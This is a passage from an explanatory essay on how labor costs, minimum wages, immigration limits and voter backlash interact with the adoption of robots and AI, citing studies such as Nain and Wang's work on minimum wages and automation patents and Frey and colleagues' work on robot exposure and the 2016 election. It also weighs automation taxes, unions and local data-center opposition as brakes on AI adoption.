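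The argument is strongest over long periods. If, hypothetically, scarce labor raised productivity growth from 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year, output per worker would be about 6 percent higher after 30 years, which could outweigh several bad harvests. Harvesting patents rose after 1964, and automation patents fell in German regions that gained low-skilled workers. Both findings support the idea that labor scarcity encourages invention.

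It is less clear that workers would benefit. Vance said that technology should enhance the value of labor, but in Acemoglu's model, labor scarcity encourages technology that makes an extra worker less valuable. Workers may still gain as goods get cheaper and new kinds of jobs appear, but this can take a long time. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) cites estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14 percent. Farm wages did not rise faster where the braceros left, and US-born workers have not gained from the recent immigration arrests.

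Vance also pointed to Canada and Britain, where productivity stagnated while immigration was high. But productivity growth has also been weak in Japan, which admitted far fewer immigrants. His administration has not followed the argument consistently, since it cut the minimum pay of guest farmworkers later that year.

### The reaction to a $25 minimum wage

Opponents of minimum wages also believe that expensive labor speeds up automation, but they treat this as a reason to keep wage floors low. They made this argument against the *Living Wage For All Act* (2026), which Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut introduced in the U.S. Senate on July 14. The bill would raise the federal minimum from $7.25 to $12 an hour in the first year, then to $25 by 2032 at large companies and by 2039 at smaller ones, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Colleagues Introduce Landmark Bill to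 Raise the National Minimum Wage* (2026). Choi and Beggin of the Washington Post wrote that the bill was unlikely to get far while Republicans controlled Congress.

The legal scholar Jonathan Turley called Murphy "the greatest friend a robot has ever had in Congress". In *The Push for a Robotic Workforce*, Turley (2026) argues that a restaurant has little reason to employ people for uniform work that a robot can do without health insurance or scheduling conflicts. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Living Wage for All Act leaves hourly workers behind* predicts that employers with more money will automate and weaker ones will close. That prediction fits the evidence on fixed costs better than Turley's argument because it accounts for firms that cannot afford the machines.

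The best evidence on this side comes from a study by Amrita Nain and Yan Wang, which the Cato Institute summarizes. They examined state and federal minimum wage increases between 1987 and 2017 and identified automation patents by words such as "robot" and "mechanize". In the two years after larger increases, firms based in the affected states applied for more automation patents, but no more patents of other kinds. The result also held for firms in neighboring counties across state borders. The rise in automation patents came mainly from small firms in manufacturing and information.

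Nain and Wang then studied workers without any college education who did routine tasks. After minimum wage increases, 10 percent more automation patents were associated with a drop of 1.6 percentage points in these workers' share of employment. This is the most serious objection to a wage floor, because total employment can stay the same while the people the law is meant to help hold fewer of the jobs. The link between patents and jobs is only a correlation, though. A patent filed in Ohio may lead to a machine used in Texas, and few machines reach a factory floor within two years of the patent application.

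*Myths vs. facts about the minimum wage* (Martinez Hickey, 2026), a guide from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute that defends minimum wages, accepts that raising the cost of low-wage labor can encourage businesses to automate. But it cites the McDonald's kiosk study to argue that minimum wages are not a main cause of automation, and adds that growing demand for work involving personal contact has created jobs that replaced the routine ones lost so far. It also argues that workers share in the gains from new machines only when institutions such as unions and minimum wages give them enough bargaining power.

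One Fair Wage (2026), an advocacy group that worked with Murphy on the bill, makes weaker arguments. It says that kiosks at the restaurant chain Panera led to 10,000 new hires, but that figure does not show how many people Panera would have hired without them. It also says that cash machines increased the number of bank tellers, an example Vance also used to calm fears about AI. Even if a machine creates jobs, that does not show whether higher wages make firms install it sooner.

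Murphy told Choi and Beggin that the job losses businesses had predicted from $15 minimum wages "did not materialize". Dube broadly agrees. In *Arindrajit Dube on Wages* (Krugman, 2026), he said that restaurant workers in states with higher minimums now earn about 8 or 9 percent more than those in the 20 states that still use $7.25, while restaurant employment per person has grown at a similar rate in both groups. He also said that the effect depends on how high the minimum is, and that economists disagree about how high it can go before it does harm.

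A $25 federal minimum would go well beyond this evidence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute cites a median effective minimum wage of $13.73 in January 2026. If that figure grew by 3 percent a year without the bill, it would reach about $16.40 in 2032 and $20.20 in 2039. The bill would then raise the floor by about 52 percent at large companies and 24 percent at small ones. The timing formula gives these results for a worker who would otherwise earn the local minimum:

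| Employer | Rise in labor cost | If the machine's cost halves yearly | If it falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, in 2032 | 52% | 7 months sooner | 23 months sooner |
| Small, in 2039 | 24% | 4 months sooner | 12 months sooner |

If the cost of AI halves every year until 2032, it will have fallen by 98 percent, and firms will have automated most tasks that depend only on that cost, with or without the bill. The bill would therefore mostly affect work that needs a robot. The studies that reassure Murphy's supporters compare states, so they can miss a chain's decision to install one system everywhere. A federal minimum raises a chain's labor costs in all the low-wage states at once, so it is more likely than a state increase to lead to such a decision.

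Murphy (2026), in *Democrats Must Propose Solutions as Big as the Problems Americans are Facing*, sees AI as a reason to raise the minimum wage. He writes that the threat of AI makes it more important to restore the economic promises that built the middle class. This argument is about how to share income, and it can be right even if a higher minimum wage speeds up automation somewhat.

### From riots to votes

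Most studies of how automation has changed votes find a shift to the right. Turley, however, predicts that workers who lose their jobs to machines will depend on the government and strengthen the socialist wing of the Democratic Party.

In 1830, English farm laborers, who could not vote, attacked the threshing machines that were replacing their main winter work, threshing grain by hand. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compared the spread of these machines with the locations of riots and found more riots where farmers had adopted them. Since farmers may have bought machines where relations with workers were already bad, the study used heavy soil as an instrument for adoption, because such soil suited wheat, the crop that early machines threshed best. This analysis confirmed the result. There was less rioting where laborers could find other work, and the machines increased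 rioting more where the enclosure of common land had made laborers poorer.

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studies voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, because someone who lost a factory job may now drive a taxi. The paper therefore estimates which occupations each person would probably have had before robots spread, and combines this with how easily machines could do that work and how fast the country was adopting robots.

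People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. The researchers' university, Bocconi, reports gaps of more than 3 percentage points, and up to 6.5 in some comparisons, when these parties averaged about 5 percent of the vote. Exposure depends partly on traits such as education, so more exposed people may have favored the radical right for other reasons. But the link remained after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalization. If automation itself increases hostility to immigrants, controlling for that hostility would hide part of automation's effect.

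Frey and colleagues studied the 2016 American presidential election. They measured robot exposure in 722 local labor markets, using each market's mix of industries and the national growth of robots in those industries from 2011 to 2015. They then compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote since 2012. The table compares a high-exposure county (at the 75th percentile) and a low-exposure one (at the 25th).

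| Estimate | Extra Republican gain in the high-exposure county |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.33 points |
| Adjusted for population, industry, offshoring and Chinese imports | 0.82 points |
| Same, comparing counties within a state | 0.36 points |
| Same, using each area's industries in 1980 as an instrument | 0.86 points |

Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if robot exposure had not grown in the years before the election. This is possible even with the smallest estimate, which implies that average exposure shifted about 0.45 points to Donald Trump, changing the margin between the candidates by 0.9 points. Trump won each of the three states by less than that. But many other influences of the same size could also have decided such a close election.

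The effect of robots on Trump's gains is uncertain. Robots are concentrated in car manufacturing, and Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012, had opposed a government bailout of carmakers. Trump may have gained in car-making areas partly because Romney had done badly there. The 1980 instrument would not remove this bias, since many of the same places already made cars then. A second instrument, based on robot adoption in Europe, might help, but it is too weak to be informative when the researchers compare counties within states.

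Politicians also responded. In *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024) found that a one standard deviation increase in a labor market's robot exposure led to about 0.8 more visits from Trump in October 2016 and 0.5 more in November. Clinton's visits showed no such pattern. Among areas with a lot of manufacturing, members of the House of Representatives voted slightly more conservatively where exposure was greater, by 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, but there was no clear effect across all areas. Representatives from exposed areas tended to become more extreme, and some in areas with little manufacturing may have moved left.

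Automation is only one cause of these political changes. Brookings reports that economic uncertainty explains at most a third of the rise in extremism in Europe, and that automation plays a smaller role. Stanig told PsyPost that he suspects the decline of unions helps explain why economic distress has benefited the right. If so, the same job losses could have different political effects in a country with strong unions.

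### Whom workers blame

The laborers of 1830 could see which machine had taken their work, and they destroyed it. Modern workers may be more likely to blame foreigners. In *Misattributed blame?*, Nicole Wu (2022) found in a national survey from the 2016 American election that people whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor limits on immigration, even after she adjusted for the usual explanations of such views. Diana Mutz (2021) also argues, in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, that Americans blame trade for job losses that are due more to automation.

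Workers in routine factory jobs can be right to fear imports even if machines are the greater threat, because these jobs are often easy both to automate and to move abroad. People are aware of the threat from machines too. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 poll in which more than a third of unemployed Americans who were able to work named automation as a main reason they had no job. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 85 percent of Americans favored limiting machines to dangerous jobs.

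Politicians influence whom people blame. Petrova and colleagues quote a June 2016 speech at a Pennsylvania metals plant in which Trump blamed globalization for lost factory jobs. The quoted passage does not mention machines. Murphy blames corporate executives and accuses the very rich of scapegoating immigrants and China.

AI may be harder to overlook than factory robots, because many people use it themselves and some employers cite it when they cut jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 percent of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But people who are concerned about AI may not blame it if they lose their own job. Wu and Mutz collected their data before ChatGPT appeared, and mostly on kinds of work that AI affects less. AI affects more people with degrees and office jobs than factory robots do, and these people have usually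 been less hostile to trade and immigration. Programmers who lose work to AI could still blame foreign programmers, who compete for the same jobs.

### A possible loop

These findings suggest a loop in which automation leads to policies that cause more automation. It requires every step in the table to hold.

| Step | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take jobs or lower pay | Good for robots in some American areas | Little sign so far in employment data for AI |
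| The losers move to the nationalist right | Studies in Europe and the United States | Modest and uncertain effects; none for AI |
| They blame trade and immigrants | Surveys from before ChatGPT | Some of them are right about trade |
| Governments respond with tariffs and immigration limits | Trump campaigned on both and introduced both | No study here traces either policy to automation |
| These policies make labor more expensive or scarce | Clear for farms that lost the braceros | Employers often move work, cut output or find other workers |
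| Firms buy more machines | Good where a suitable machine is on sale | Hardly tested for AI |

The fourth step has the least support. Petrova and colleagues did not examine votes on tariffs or immigration, and Trump had other reasons for his policies on both, including competition from China and the large number of border crossings. The last step relies on studies such as *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots*, which examine minimum wages and do not show that tariffs have the same effect.

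The loop would also weaken quickly. Suppose a party would make labor 10 percent more expensive if elected, and a wave of automation raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. The expected rise in labor cost is then 0.5 percent, which brings AI adoption forward by less than three days if AI's cost halves every year. Even if the chance rose by 50 points, adoption would come less than four weeks sooner. The loop matters more for robots, whose cost falls more slowly, and in very close elections, where a small shift in votes can bring in a program of tariffs and arrests.

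The loop can work even if voters are not mistaken. Vance openly combines tariffs and immigration limits with advanced robotics, so a government can choose these policies partly because it expects them to speed up automation. But governments could break the loop by compensating the people who lose from automation. Colantone, one of the European researchers, told Bocconi University that firms adopting robots tend to be successful and so produce income that governments could redistribute, unlike industries that imports have destroyed.

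### Policies that make AI more expensive

If voters blame AI instead, they may support policies that slow automation. Raising the cost of AI has the opposite effect to raising the cost of labor. If a government raised both by 10 percent, the timing of automation would not change, but firms would pay more whether they used workers or AI, and would probably produce less.

An automation tax, which could be charged on each robot or on AI spending, is the most direct way to raise the cost of machines. It would have little effect on tasks where AI is already much cheaper than workers. If AI costs 30 cents for each dollar of work it replaces, the tax would have to exceed 230 percent to make the worker cheaper, ignoring the cost of checking the AI's work. The tax would also apply to AI that doesn't replace anyone, such as a tool that helps a nurse write notes faster. Lawmakers could try to tax only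 AI that replaces workers, but they would have to estimate how many people each company would have employed without it.

Unions can slow AI adoption without a tax. Dube told Krugman that Swedish union contracts require employers to negotiate over new technology, including AI, although it is too early to know what effect this will have. If the cost of AI halves every year, a six-month delay from such talks would more than offset the effect of a 40 percent wage rise on when a firm that would adopt AI anyway does so. A firm that promises not to lay anyone off can still use AI, but it saves money only if it finds other useful work for its employees or waits for some of them to leave.

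Unions also raise wages, which encourages automation, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found more robots in countries where union bargaining was stronger. The net effect therefore depends on a contract's terms and on how many workers it covers. About 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and few others have a union contract. In France only about 10 percent of workers are members, but contracts cover 98 percent of jobs because unions bargain for whole industries. Dube suggests that American states could set rules on AI through industry boards of workers, employers and officials, like the one that sets pay in Minnesota's nursing homes.

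Local opposition to data centers could also slow AI adoption by making computing scarcer and AI more expensive. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are poor evidence of a backlash against automation. If the price of AI were halving every year and restrictions raised it by 10 percent nationwide, a firm held back only by that price would automate about 50 days later. The insurer in the earlier example would pay only 5 cents more per claim. The effect would be smaller if companies built the same data centers in other towns.
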